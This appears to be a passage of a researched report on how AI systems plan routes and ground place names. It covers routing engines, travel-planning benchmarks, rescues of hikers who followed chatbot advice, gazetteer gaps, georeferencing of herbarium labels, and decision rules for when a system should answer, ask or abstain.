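
No shorter route can turn up later, because every junction still to be checked is at least as far away. A later method, A*, adds an estimate of the remaining distance so the search spends less time going the wrong way. Both methods guarantee the best route according to the data. *MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found language models unreliable at such problems when working alone.

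This suggests dividing the work between the model and mapping services, as Song and colleagues describe in their test of route-planning agents. For a request such as "Plan a driving route to Shanghai Disneyland that avoids tolls", the model extracts the destination, the mode of travel and the preference. A place search then turns the name into coordinates. After the inputs are validated, the routing service calculates the path, and the model describes the result.

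CRAFT, the planner that Elmahallawy and Eldawy built for Southern California, follows the same principle and runs every request on the real road network. It answered up to 93% of requests correctly. It also recognised almost all of the 50 requests that had no valid answer, while the commercial models nearly always missed them. In at most 3.5% of cases, CRAFT reported no route when one existed.

An engine handles only the conditions its designers included. A rival planner in the same comparison was not built for electric cars, and it answered only the 92 of 200 electric-car route requests that needed no charging stop. Plain language models also did best on requests to visit as many places as possible, where the number of possible combinations is so large that CRAFT's method struggled too.

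### How errors get back in

A routing engine will calculate a valid route even if it is given the wrong Victoria Park as the starting point. Even with the right park, the starting point may not lie on any road or path in the graph, so the program has to move it to a nearby junction. Elmahallawy and Eldawy did this with real places missing from their map so that they could still score the routes. Moving the point is usually harmless in a city, but in the mountains the nearest junction might be across a river from the trailhead.

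The model can also request the wrong mode of travel. If a walker in the made-up valley asks how far the lake is and the model requests a driving route, the engine returns 2 km, which is calculated from correct data but is wrong for someone on foot.

The model can also introduce errors when it retells the engine's directions. It may change a left turn to a right, or drop a step, as GPT-5 sometimes did in the London transport test by Yang and colleagues. Checking the road names would miss a reversed turn, because "left onto Mill Road" and "right onto Mill Road" contain the same name. The safest approach is for a program to insert the directions unchanged and let the model write only the text around them. If the model writes the directions, a checker would need to compare each road and turn, in order, with the engine's list. There seem to be no published figures on how often current models make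 these mistakes.

Finally, the graph may be wrong. If a ferry is missing, the engine returns a long detour or no route, which gives the traveller some reason to be suspicious. A seasonal track stored without its closing dates is worse, because the engine returns it in January like any other path.

Graphs can also contain links that don't exist on the ground. In November 2023, a helicopter team rescued a man from a cliff on Mount Fromme, near Vancouver. Rescuers believed he had followed a nonexistent trail shown on Google Maps, according to The Star's *Hiker follows Google Maps to steep cliffside and gets stranded in Canada* (2023). It was the third call-out to the mountain in recent months, according to CTV News' *Search and rescue team warns against Google Maps*. A language model that took its route from the same map would have repeated the mistake and could have cited the map as its source.

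### Scores on everyday routes

*MobilityBench* is the most detailed test of this process. Its 100,000 requests come from anonymised voice queries to Amap, a large Chinese map service, and cover more than 350 cities in 22 countries. The researchers tested models on a sample of 7,098 requests, using map service responses recorded in advance so that traffic conditions were the same for every model.

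The table shows results for agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. An answer is correct only if it meets every condition in the request.

| Model | Extracted all conditions | Delivered a complete answer | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 88.8% | 84.4% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 90.8% | 85.0% | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.2% | 80.2% | 62.2% |
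| GPT-5.2 | 89.7% | 79.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.8% | 63.8% | 53.8% |

The models that best understood the requests did not give the most correct answers, so understanding was not the main difficulty. Many runs never delivered a complete answer, perhaps partly because the researchers stopped each agent after ten steps. These failures annoy users but are easy to notice, so the gap between the last two columns matters more for safety. Gemini delivered a complete but wrong answer to about 15% of requests, or nearly one in five of the answers it delivered.

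All the models did worst on requests with preferences, such as going via People's Square or avoiding a named road. Song and colleagues also tried agents that write a full plan before calling any tool. They conclude that going step by step generally works better, but it was better for only 7 of the 11 models, and planning ahead worked best for requests with preferences.

The scores may be slightly too high. When an agent's call did not exactly match a recorded one, the replay system could accept a similar name or a nearby point, so a small error in the start point might not have lowered the score. The sample also leaves out ambiguous requests, because agents could not ask the user questions.

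These models are about a year old, and newer ones are probably much better at simple routes. The lightweight GPT-6 Luna got every routing question right in Choudhary and colleagues' small-town test once it had a routing tool. But that test had no requests to avoid tolls or pass through a particular square, so it doesn't show whether newer models can handle the hardest part of *MobilityBench*.

### Scores on whole trips

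TravelPlanner, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early test of multi-day itineraries. Models used tools such as flight and restaurant search, and a program checked whether their plans followed common sense and met the user's requirements. Song and colleagues object that such tests evaluate only the itinerary, not the actual routes.

Its successors test connections more closely. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) requires a flight or train with a feasible schedule between cities, and a feasible way to get from each activity to the next within a city. *TravelEval* (2026) separately measures fabricated attractions, visits outside opening hours, and the difference between planned and actual travel time between cities. A plan that allows two hours for a five-hour train journey would pass a test that checks only whether the two cities have a rail link.

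How a test combines its checks affects what a high score means. *Trip+* sorts its feasibility checks into three groups and averages the share passed in each. Suppose one group has four checks and a plan fails only one of them, the check on transfers. Its score is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92, even though the traveller would get stuck partway. *GroupTravelBench* gives the same plan a zero because a plan must pass all nine of its checks to count as valid. Averages help developers track progress, but the stricter score matters more to travellers.

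Under strict scoring, small error rates add up quickly. *WorldTravel* (2026) has 150 tasks, each with more than 15 linked time constraints on average. The best of ten models produced a feasible plan 32.67% of the time from text and 19.33% from screenshots of web pages. If errors were independent, a model that handled each constraint correctly 93% of the time would get all 15 right in 0.93¹⁵ ≈ 34% of plans, so the low score is compatible with fairly good performance on each constraint. In practice the errors are linked, since a late train disrupts everything after it. Feasibility fell sharply beyond about ten constraints.

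When *WorldTravel* gave the models every relevant fact correctly, they still scored only 36.67% on the tasks with the most tightly linked constraints, so better data would not have fixed most of these plans. This fits the results for CRAFT, where an ordinary program did the calculation. Access to a map helps avoid invented stops, but avoiding impossible schedules seems to require a program that calculates times or at least checks them.

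Researchers disagree about whether the data in such tests should be real. *TripTailor* (2025) criticises simulated data as unrealistic and uses more than 500,000 real points of interest. Qi and colleagues defend the artificial data in *TREK*, 212,530 records across 375 cities, because they control it completely. For routes, artificial data can't reveal how often a real map lacks a ferry, but real data make it hard to tell a false connection from an unrecorded one. *TripScore* (2025) removes this ambiguity in its grading instructions, which treat any transport, hotel or attraction from outside the supplied text as a hallucination, so a real bus that the text doesn't mention counts as an error.

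*LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a research survey, points out that an agent's plan can meet the time and budget limits even when the agent has made up missing details or failed to verify important ones.

### Walkers who followed AI advice

The clearest documented cases of bad route advice come from mountain and coastal rescues. In most of them, both the places and the paths were real.

In July 2026 two Lithuanian walkers in Poland's Tatra mountains wanted a shorter way to the Valley of Five Ponds. A chatbot told them to cross Świnicka Ławka, according to the rescue service's statement in Lrytas' *Lietuvių žygis kalnuose baigėsi gelbėjimo operacija* (2026). They got stuck, and a helicopter took them off the mountain. Great Walks' *A.I leads Polish hikers astray* (2026), which gets their nationality wrong, names the chatbot as ChatGPT and describes the traverse as steep and exposed, with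 sections of scrambling. The link exists and walkers may use it, so the route could pass every condition in the definition above. Catching the problem would require a difficulty grade for each path and some knowledge of the people asking.

Other cases involved conditions that change with time. Upworthy's *ChatGPT told hikers to cross the river at high tide* reports that in October 2025 two people walked to Sully Island in Wales at a time ChatGPT had said was safe, and the rising sea surrounded them. A causeway like this closes at every high tide, so a system can check it only with a tide table. Futurism's *Wrong Trail* describes two hikers near Vancouver who had used ChatGPT and Google Maps and were wearing flat-soled sneakers when they reached spring snow on Unnecessary Mountain. Rescuers brought them boots.

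On Mount Shasta in California, the main failures were in timing and supplies. Three novices told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for the route and the packing list. They planned an eight-hour ascent, left at 3 a.m. and reached the top at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. On the way down in the dark, they strayed into a canyon. ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) quotes the sheriff's office as saying that Gemini had advised them to bring far too little food and water. The Clear Creek route is real and needs no technical climbing, so it would have passed a route check. Turning back at noon would have helped, and so might a realistic estimate of their walking time.

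It can be hard to tell how much an AI contributed to a route error. In October 2026 a helicopter crew rescued Bryce Gowryluk, 16, from the Widowmaker Arete on Crown Mountain in British Columbia, and news reports blamed Anthropic's Claude for his route. Gowryluk disputes this. Haro (2026) reports in *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* that he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, and used Claude mostly to decide what to pack. He had mistaken the arete for Crown Couloir, the route he meant to climb, according to IT之家's *16岁少年用Claude规划登山路线被困悬崖，事后表示不责怪AI* (2026), which retells a New York Times report. If so, he made the false match himself on the mountain, and no check of the written plan could have prevented it.

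These cases also don't show that AI has made rescues more common. Peterson (2026) reports in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* that the share of Grand Teton visitors who use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. Yet the team on Mount Shasta expects an average year, with around a dozen rescues. Wyoming had recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024. At that pace, the 2026 total would be just under 390, slightly above 2024 and well below 2025.

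## Real places that no gazetteer lists

A failed lookup can mean that the model invented the place or that the gazetteer omits a real one. Which is more likely depends on how often the model invents names and how complete the gazetteer is.

### How much a failed lookup proves

Bayes' rule combines the two. Let i be the share of the model's names that are inventions, f the share of inventions that get a false match, and c the share of real names that the lookup finds. Then

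P(invented, given a failed lookup) = i(1 − f) / [i(1 − f) + (1 − i)(1 − c)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the place names a model produces are invented, and that a gazetteer lookup finds 90% of the real names but also matches 10% of the invented ones. Out of 1,000 names, 20 are invented, and the lookup fails for 18 of them. It also fails for 98 of the 980 real names. Only 18 of the 116 failures, or about 16%, are inventions, so a system that deleted every unmatched name would remove more than five real places for each invented one. If the lookup found 99.5% of real names, it would fail for only about five of them, and about 79% of the failures would be inventions.

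Other made-up inputs show how far the answer can move:

| Share of names invented | Share of real names found | Chance that a failed lookup means an invention |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.5% | 79% |
| 2% | 90% | 16% |
| 2% | 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 25% | 90% | 75% |

The last row is closer to the case of an ungrounded model that names restaurants from memory. For such a model, even a mediocre gazetteer gives fairly good evidence.

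In poorly mapped regions, models probably invent more names, which makes a failed lookup more suspicious, but gazetteers also miss more real places. In the table, when a region has five times the invention rate of the well-mapped case and half of its places are missing from the gazetteer, only 17% of unmatched names are invented, compared with 79% in the well-mapped case. A single worldwide rule that treats unmatched names as false would therefore delete mostly real places in the regions with the worst maps. A system needs a separate estimate of c for each region and kind of place, since a gazetteer may list every town in a country but hardly any of its cafés.

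In *Arukikata Travelogue Dataset with Geographic Entity Mention, Coreference, and Link Annotation* (2023), Higashiyama, Ouchi and colleagues had annotators look up the places in 100 Japanese accounts of trips within Japan. The annotators found an OpenStreetMap entry for 74% of the named facilities, such as temples, stations and parks. If the formula uses 74% and the other inputs stay the same, only 7% of failed lookups would be for invented places. The annotators used several search engines, so a program limited to one search would probably find fewer facilities.

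When OpenStreetMap returned no match for a place, they tried Wikidata, Wikipedia and ordinary web pages, and marked the place as not found only if all of these failed. A second source helps most when its gaps are independent of the first one's. Two independent gazetteers that each found 90% of real names would together miss 1%, and the 16% in the first example would rise to about 62%. But the places one gazetteer lacks tend to be small, new or informally named, and other gazetteers often lack them for the same reasons.

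### Deciding that no record fits

Programs that link names to databases must decide for every name whether any record fits, and the usual methods for deciding that none does (a NIL decision) fail in different ways.

*Learn to Not Link* (2023) sets the minimum score for a link at 0.5 and calculates the score as

s = λ · (similarity of meaning) + (1 − λ) · (similarity of type)

where λ sets the balance between the two. The second term works like the type test that rejects Weldborough as a match for the hot springs.

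*USFD at KBP 2011* (2012) describes another threshold, on the gap between the two best scores. If the gap is too small, the program returns NIL. This works better for ambiguous names than for missing ones. Two parks called Victoria Park would score almost equally and produce a NIL, although both exist. For the invented springs, Weldborough might score far above every other candidate and be accepted.

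A trained classifier can combine several signals. *Neural Entity Linking* lists signals such as the best candidate's score and whether a separate program also recognised the name. The classifier needs training examples of names without records, which are scarce for places.

Language models tend to underuse a "none of these" option. *It's All About the Confidence* found that a model asked to choose a record or return nothing was biased towards choosing one. The paper reports better results on most collections from asking first whether any candidate fits and then, if so, which one.

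Their results also show, as Bayes' rule predicts, that NIL decisions are less reliable when few names lack a record. In a collection of classical commentaries, only 2.4% of names lacked a record, and about nine in ten of the system's NIL decisions were wrong. In music periodicals, 29% of names lacked a record, and just over four in ten NIL decisions were wrong. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the system wrongly rejected 5–9% of the listed names in the commentaries, compared with about a quarter in the periodicals. But names without records were so rare in the commentaries that false rejections still outnumbered correct ones.

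*Beyond Single-Negative Preference* describes a method that trains a model to prefer the right answer, including NIL, to every wrong candidate. This raised accuracy on names in the category for missing records from 48.4% to 62.1%. However, adding the selection step to the search raised accuracy on unlisted names by up to 36 percentage points and lowered it on listed names by up to 26 points. The trained model returned NIL in all 50 test cases with an empty candidate list, so the difficulty is in rejecting plausible candidates.

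These tests mix places with people and organisations. Halterman's test is probably still the best evidence on places alone. When the right answer was to reject every candidate, the system did so only about half the time.

A NIL label can also go out of date. Annotators marked "rue des Moulins" in an old French-language newspaper as having no Wikidata record, and the trained model later linked it to one. The researchers consider the link plausible, but it may equally be a false match, because many French-speaking towns have a street with that name. They also cite San Francisco, which somebody had labelled NIL, presumably by mistake.

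### Place names on herbarium labels

The most detailed study of unlisted places uses plant specimen records. A collector's label usually describes where the plant grew, often in relation to a nearby landmark, and many records also have coordinates. In *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026) extracted the place names from 13,746 such descriptions in New Zealand's Allan Herbarium.

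Researchers checked each place name against New Zealand's official gazetteer, GeoNames and OpenStreetMap, and found 520 names that matched none of them. They examined a random 50 of these by hand and confirmed that 30 were real places missing from all three sources. The other 20 were mostly variants of listed names, such as "Hutt Road" for Hutt Motorway and "Cobb V." for Cobb Valley, or ordinary words such as "Airport" that the program had mistaken for names.

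If the same 60% holds for all 520, about 312 are truly unlisted. The sample of 50 is small, so the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 240 to 380. The count may also be too low, because the researchers accepted inexact matches with the official list and so will have treated some unlisted places with similar names as listed. They divide the 312 by the 13,746 descriptions to get about 2%, but one name can appear in several descriptions, so the share of descriptions affected could be higher.

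The confirmed names were all real places, even though three lookups had failed for each. This is what we would expect from Bayes' rule, since the writers were botanists recording where they stood. New Zealand is well mapped, and the researchers expect more unlisted names in countries with poorer maps.

The names include farm stations, survey marks, a school, a youth camp and the Cave Rock Tearooms, which appear on a label from 1971. Many of the names are historical, and historical gazetteers can help with some of them. Wijegunarathna and colleagues describe one, the World Historical Gazetteer, that users can search by period. A match there shows that a place once existed, but doesn't establish that it still does.

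Other names are in current use but informal, and *A natural language processing and geospatial clustering framework* (2018) proposes collecting them from housing advertisements that include coordinates.

### Locating Cabstand

One of the unlisted names is Cabstand, a road junction on Banks Peninsula that appears in a government walking guide. Four labels mention it:

| Position of the specimen | Latitude | Longitude | Where Cabstand should be |
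|---|---|---|---|
| Near Cabstand | −43.8030 | 173.0210 | Close to this point |
| North of Cabstand | −43.7949 | 173.0210 | South of this point |
| South of Cabstand | −43.8093 | 173.0172 | North of this point |
| Southeast of Cabstand | −43.8039 | 173.0259 | Northwest of this point |

Each label gives a plant's position relative to Cabstand, so reversing the direction gives Cabstand's position relative to the plant. Taken literally, the three directions put the junction in a strip about one kilometre from north to south, west of the last specimen. The specimen collected near Cabstand lies inside that strip.

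Fernando and colleagues compared three ways of doing this automatically.

The deterministic method turns each relation into a region on the map. "North" becomes everything north of a line, and "near" becomes a circle. The method then takes the centre of the area where all the regions overlap. If one label is slightly wrong, the regions may not overlap, and the method then gives no answer.

The probabilistic method gives every possible location a score instead. Let d be the distance in kilometres from a possible location to the specimen, d₀ the distance stated on the label, and θ the angle in degrees between the stated direction and the actual one. Each label adds one of these amounts:

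- near: −d/14
- direction only: −θ²/(2 · 47²)
- direction and distance: −θ²/(2 · 47²) − (d − d₀)²/(2 · 4²)

The program adds up the amounts from all the labels and picks the location with the highest total. It first tries points 3 kilometres apart, then searches around the best one in finer steps, down to 200 metres. A label that disagrees with the others lowers the right location's total but doesn't rule that location out.

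The constants come from 1,485 other descriptions of places with known locations. The 47° is the median error in the stated directions, so half of them were off by more than the 45° between north and northeast. Collectors' directions are evidently much rougher than they sound, which helps explain why strict overlaps often fail.

For the third method, the researchers gave the descriptions and coordinates to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and asked it for a location. They replaced the real name with "Kolombo" so the model could not rely on memory.

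They tested all three on 365 places that the official gazetteer does list, with the coordinates hidden. Each place appeared in at least three descriptions.

| Method | Median error | Mean error | Within 1 km | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1.72 km | 9.19 km | 20.3% | 108 places |
| Probabilistic | 1.43 km | 8.95 km | 36.0% | None |
| GPT-5.1, coordinates only | 1.85 km | 6.23 km | 30.9% | None |
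| GPT-5.1, with its reasoning | 1.80 km | 5.89 km | 28.1% | None |

The probabilistic method was the most precise in typical cases, while GPT-5.1 made fewer very large errors. When the labels gave only directions, the probabilistic method's median error rose to 5.25 kilometres, compared with 1.41 for GPT-5.1 with reasoning. This is because, without a "near" or a distance, the formula scores a point 50 kilometres south of a specimen as highly as a point one kilometre south. GPT-5.1 seems to have done better partly by giving more weight to descriptions that agreed with one another.

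Both methods were more than 161 kilometres off for two places, Fog Peak and Rockdale, because the specimens were collected far from the gazetteer's locations. The researchers suspect errors in the data. The collectors may instead have meant a different Rockdale that the gazetteer lacks, in which case the answer key would contain a false match.

The test probably overstates slightly how well the methods work. Listed places may be better known than unlisted ones, and most names have fewer than the three descriptions the test requires. In the data that supplied the constants, 365 listed places had enough descriptions for the test, while 1,204 had only one or two. The method also treats every place as a point, so it cannot yet handle a river or a valley.

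GPT-5.1 placed the made-up name "Kolombo" within a couple of kilometres of a real location about half the time, because the location came entirely from the labels. So a calculated location is not evidence that a place exists. The evidence comes from the labels, which several people may have written independently after visiting the spot. If three websites copied an AI-written article about Weldborough Hot Springs, a program would find four mentions of the place, but all four would come from a single source that wasn't based on a visit.

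Some methods don't need such mentions. Fernando and colleagues describe Bhugol, an earlier system that can estimate a place's location from listed places whose names begin or end similarly. Its average errors often exceed 100 kilometres, and it would presumably assign a location to an invented name with a typical local ending just as readily as to a real one.

### Places with a description but no name

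Some unlisted places have no name, only a description such as "just north of the town". An ordinary geocoder finds the town and ignores the rest of the description. In *Coordinates from Context*, Masis and O'Connor (2025) instead asked models to return a bounding box, a rectangle defined by its minimum and maximum latitude and longitude. A box can represent an area such as "midway between Winsford and Crewe" better than a point can.

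They first separated knowledge of places from reasoning about them, using 1,000 descriptions drawn from Wikipedia. When Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, was given only a place's name and country, its boxes were off by 333 kilometres on average. When it was given a description without the name, plus the coordinates of the places mentioned, the average error was 36 kilometres. The other two models also did much better with the coordinates.

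This suggests dividing the work as in route planning, with a geocoder locating the towns and the model working out what "north of" means. With Google Maps as the geocoder, a smaller Qwen model trained for the task had an average error of 241 kilometres. When another language model supplied the towns' coordinates from memory, the error was 628 kilometres. Even with Google Maps, the boxes covered just 38% of the true area, and only 20% of the area inside them was correct.

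Two mistakes were common. The models sometimes dropped or added a minus sign, which can move a place from the United States to Asia. A program could catch this by checking that the box is near the towns in the description. The models also often drew the box around the towns themselves, which makes it too large when the place lies between them. These were open models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer such errors.

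Specimen labels often describe a location relative to several places. One New Zealand label puts a fungus 10 kilometres north of Lake Wanaka, one kilometre north of Makarora and near Pipson Creek. The same group at Massey University studied such descriptions in *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, January 2026). They trained a separate copy of the small model Mistral 7B for each region to turn a description directly into coordinates. They compared these models with GEOLocate, an established program for specimen labels, and with a simple method that looks up the place names and averages their locations.

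| Region | Trained Mistral, within 10 km | GEOLocate | Averaged place names |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 70% | 45% | 23% |
| United States | 35% | 56% | 13% |
| New York State | 85% | 56% | 32% |
| Mexico (in Spanish) | 76% | 30% | 16% |

The American result was weak because about 30,000 records were spread over a whole country. With about 150,000 records, the share placed within 10 kilometres rose to 61%. In New Zealand, GPT-5 placed at most 59% of a sample of 500 within 10 kilometres, compared with 71% for the trained model.

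Much of this advantage probably comes from local knowledge. A model trained only on Australian records placed just 2.3% of the New Zealand descriptions within 10 kilometres. In New York, the median error was 83 metres, which is hard to achieve by reasoning from a written description. The researchers removed duplicate descriptions but split the rest at random between training and testing, so the training data may often have included a near-duplicate of a test description from the same collecting trip.

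The model located longer descriptions more accurately. In New Zealand, it placed 49% of descriptions under 30 characters within 10 kilometres of the correct location, compared with 77% of those over 120 characters, which contain more place names, distances and directions. A chatbot's mention of "a quiet beach near Devonport" contains very few details that a program could use to locate the beach.

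## When to decline, ask or give a less precise answer

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for directions to the Copper Kettle, an imaginary café in Launceston, and no record clearly fits. The system has five main options:

| Response | Possible wording | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give the best match | "The Copper Pot is on Mill Street." | It may be a different café |
| Give the surrounding area | "It's in Launceston, but I don't have an address." | Too vague for directions, and false if there is no such café |
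| Ask the user | "Do you know the street, or another name for it?" | Takes time, and the user may not know |
| Report the failed search | "I found no café of that name in Launceston on OpenStreetMap." | Leaves the traveller without directions |
| Decline | "I can't help with that café." | Gives no reason and no idea what to try next |

A system can also combine these, for example by reporting the failed search and then asking for the street.

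### "No record" and "no such place"

When a search for a café in Launceston finds no match, a system can say "I found no café of that name", and a program can confirm this from the search log. To support the claim that the café does not exist, the system would need a complete list of the town's cafés. Complete lists do exist for countries and provinces, so a system can safely deny that France has a region called Weldborough.

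Sometimes a search finds no match because the search itself is at fault. *Wrong yet Confident* lists a failure in which every address search limited to the country code PR, for Puerto Rico, came back empty. It also notes that some rural homes have never had an address, so no geocoder could find them by one.

The best response also depends on who supplied the name. A traveller who asks about the Copper Kettle should be told that the search found no match, because they may know from experience that it exists. If the model generated the name, as with Weldborough Hot Springs, the system can leave it out and say that it found fewer than seven hot springs.

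### When a guess is worth making

Give a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −k points and an abstention 0. If the system has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + k) > k, so the system should answer only if

p > k/(1 + k)

The penalty k is a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong café tip would only send someone on a short walk, k might be 0.5, and a 34% chance of being right is enough to give the answer. If a wrong address would send an ambulance to the other side of town, k might be 99, and the system should give the address only when the chance of being right is above 99%.

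The ambulance example also shows a weakness in the rule, which scores abstaining as 0 even though abstaining can do harm when somebody is waiting for help. If abstaining scores −m instead, the threshold falls to (k − m)/(1 + k). With k = 99 and m = 50, the threshold is 49%, so a dispatcher with no other information should send the ambulance to a location that is about as likely to be wrong as right. In practice the dispatcher would first ask the caller for a landmark or a cross street.

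### Answering with a larger area

Models name the right country more often than the right county, so a broader answer is more likely to be right but also less useful. Suppose an exact address has a 70% chance of being right and is worth 1 point, while the district has a 98% chance and is worth 0.4. With k = 4, the address scores 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5, and the district scores 0.4 × 0.98 − 4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.31. The best choice changes with the penalty:

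| Penalty k | Exact address | District | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.38 | Exact address |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.31 | District |
| 99 | −29.00 | −1.59 | Neither |

Asking the user a question may score higher than all of these. If we deduct 0.1 points for trying the user's patience and the reply raises the chance of a correct address to 95%, then with k = 4 the score is 0.95 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.65. Questions work best when one fact separates the candidates, such as the city for Victoria Park. They help much less with an invented place, since no further detail will make it real.

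The 98% for the district also assumes that the place exists. An answer worth v points when right is worth giving only if p > k/(v + k), which for the district is 4/4.4, or 91%. If there is more than a 9% chance that the name is invented, the district is not worth giving either. In the earlier example of a gazetteer that finds 90% of real names, a name that failed the lookup had a 16% chance of being invented. The district would then score at most 0.4 × 0.84 − 4 × 0.16 ≈ −0.30, and the system would do better to report the failed search. A less precise answer is suitable when the user knows that the name is real, or when a reliable source mentions it without an address.

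### Area centres that look like exact addresses

Many geocoders already return a less precise location when they can't find an exact match, but they return it as a pair of coordinates, which looks the same whether it marks a front door or the middle of a county.

Google's geocoder attaches two warnings. One is a location type, which GoogleMapsApi's *Enum GeocodeLocationType* describes for programmers:

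- ROOFTOP is a precise location.
- RANGE_INTERPOLATED is an estimate between two known points, usually on a road.
- GEOMETRIC_CENTER is the middle of something larger, such as a street or region.
- APPROXIMATE is a rough location.

The other is a partial-match flag, which, according to Google's *Geocoder class*, marks results that do not exactly match the request. Google notes that partial matches most often occur for street addresses that do not exist in the stated locality, so the flag is a useful sign of an invented address. It also appears for misspellings such as "21 Henr St, Bristol", which partly matches both Henry Street and Henrietta Street.

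A response posted on Google Issue Tracker shows how easily a program can lose these warnings. It places Chibu, a village in Shimane, Japan, at 36.0139223, 133.0395309. Seven decimal places imply precision to about a centimetre, but the response also has the type APPROXIMATE, the partial-match flag and a rectangle around the village measuring roughly 4.6 by 7.3 kilometres. The point is less than 200 metres from the middle of that rectangle, so if somebody had asked for a guesthouse in Chibu, the real building could be over 4 kilometres away. A program that kept only the coordinates could not detect this possible error.

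Sometimes the warnings are missing or wrong. *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) reports that Google's geocoder returned a single result for "123 Main St", an address found in many American towns, without indicating that there were others. In some cases it also left out the partial-match flag when the returned address clearly differed from the request. More recently, *Wrong yet Confident* reported a Google result of type ROOFTOP that was in the wrong city, 56 kilometres from the delivery point. This error could be detected because the delivery point's coordinates were already known. A chatbot that starts from a written address usually has no known coordinates to check the result against.

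Even a correct record of a rural address can mislead. *Wrong yet Confident* explains that these addresses are often tied to the point where the property meets the highway, not to the house.

Treating every returned result as a success is also risky. *MESSY STREETS* found that commercial geocoders almost always returned a result and open-source ones often did not, but that they differed comparatively little in accuracy. A safer system would store the location type and the rectangle with the coordinates, and write "somewhere in Chibu" whenever the record covers the whole village.

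### Trading answers for fewer errors

A system that declines more often usually gets a smaller share of its answers wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off, with one point for each threshold for answering. Risk is the share of answers that are wrong. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and "answer rate" is a clearer name for it here because "coverage" can also mean how many places a gazetteer lists.

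The British news experiment by Bisiani and colleagues supplies two such points for place names, one for taking the most common answer from three models and one for accepting only unanimous answers. Applying the scoring rule to the results gives:

| Policy | Answer rate | Wrong answers among those given | Score per name, k = 0.5 | Score per name, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every name | 100% | 13% | 0.81 | 0.35 |
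| Answer only when all three agree | 68% | 3% | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The majority answer was right for about 66% of the disputed names. This is well above the 33% threshold for k = 0.5 but below the 80% threshold for k = 4, so the better policy depends on k.

The shape of the curve depends on how well the system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes this ability, called discrimination, from calibration. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which answers to withhold.

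Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It was 0.71 in the simulation, and published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, the model would discard about 28% of its correct answers, and that share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

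These figures are for models working from memory. A system with a gazetteer has outside evidence, so it should discriminate better, at least in well-mapped areas. Comparing the 68% of unanimous names with the rest shows that even a crude signal can separate place names quite well when the models can choose from a list of real districts.

### Where the probabilities come from

The decision rule needs a probability, and a lookup rarely provides one. There are several substitutes.

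A developer can convert similarity scores into probabilities by taking several hundred names with known records and counting how often matches at each score are correct. Without this step, a score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90% chance of being right. The sample should also include invented names, or the probabilities will be too high.

A small gap between the scores of the top two candidates points to ambiguity more than to a missing place, so the gap is most useful for deciding when to ask a question.

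The system asks the same model the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. This catches random guesses, but a model with a strong false association may give the same wrong place, such as Weldborough, every time.

*I-CALM* (2026) prompts a model for a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each answer. If the model lacks the answer, it must abstain first and then give its best guess with a separate confidence score. An application can then report the abstention or fall back on the guess. But *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a review, cites a study in which stated confidence was higher than actual accuracy for every model tested.

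**Token probabilities.** *I-CALM* also calculates confidence from the probabilities of the n pieces of text in the answer:

confidence = exp[(1/n) · Σ log p(piece)]

This is the geometric mean, which can be misleading for place names. In the earlier Tasmanian example, the model gave "Weldborough" a probability of 0.6 and "Hot" 0.9. If "Springs" follows at 0.99, the confidence is 0.81, just over the 80% threshold for k = 4. The invented name passes because its last two words are easy to predict after the first.

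A conformal set is a set of candidate records guaranteed to include the right one at a chosen minimum rate. Suppose a developer has 99 names with known records and wants the set to include the right record at least 90% of the time. The system scores the right record for each name, sorts these scores from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cutoff. For a new name, it keeps every candidate that scores at or above the cutoff. If one candidate remains, the system can answer. If several remain, it can ask the user which one they mean, or name an area that contains them all. If none remains, it can report that it found no match.

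The guarantee holds only if the new names resemble the 99 in the sample. It therefore doesn't cover invented places, which have no correct record, and it may fail for villages in Ghana if the sample came from American news. *GeoConformal prediction* (2024) partly addresses this by giving nearby examples more weight. In a test on temperatures, the ordinary method gave every location an interval 1.15 wide, while the weighted one gave widths from 0.3 to 1.5. The same idea could set a separate cutoff for place names in each region with enough labelled examples.

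A related method, conformal abstention, limits how often a system gives a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this error rate is calculated over all questions, including those the system declines. If a system receives 100 names, answers 20 and gets 5 of those wrong, its error rate is 5% by this measure, but a quarter of the answers users see are false. The paper also cites evidence that a model's confidence can become unreliable when the subject matter changes, so a threshold set on trivia questions may not work for trailhead names.

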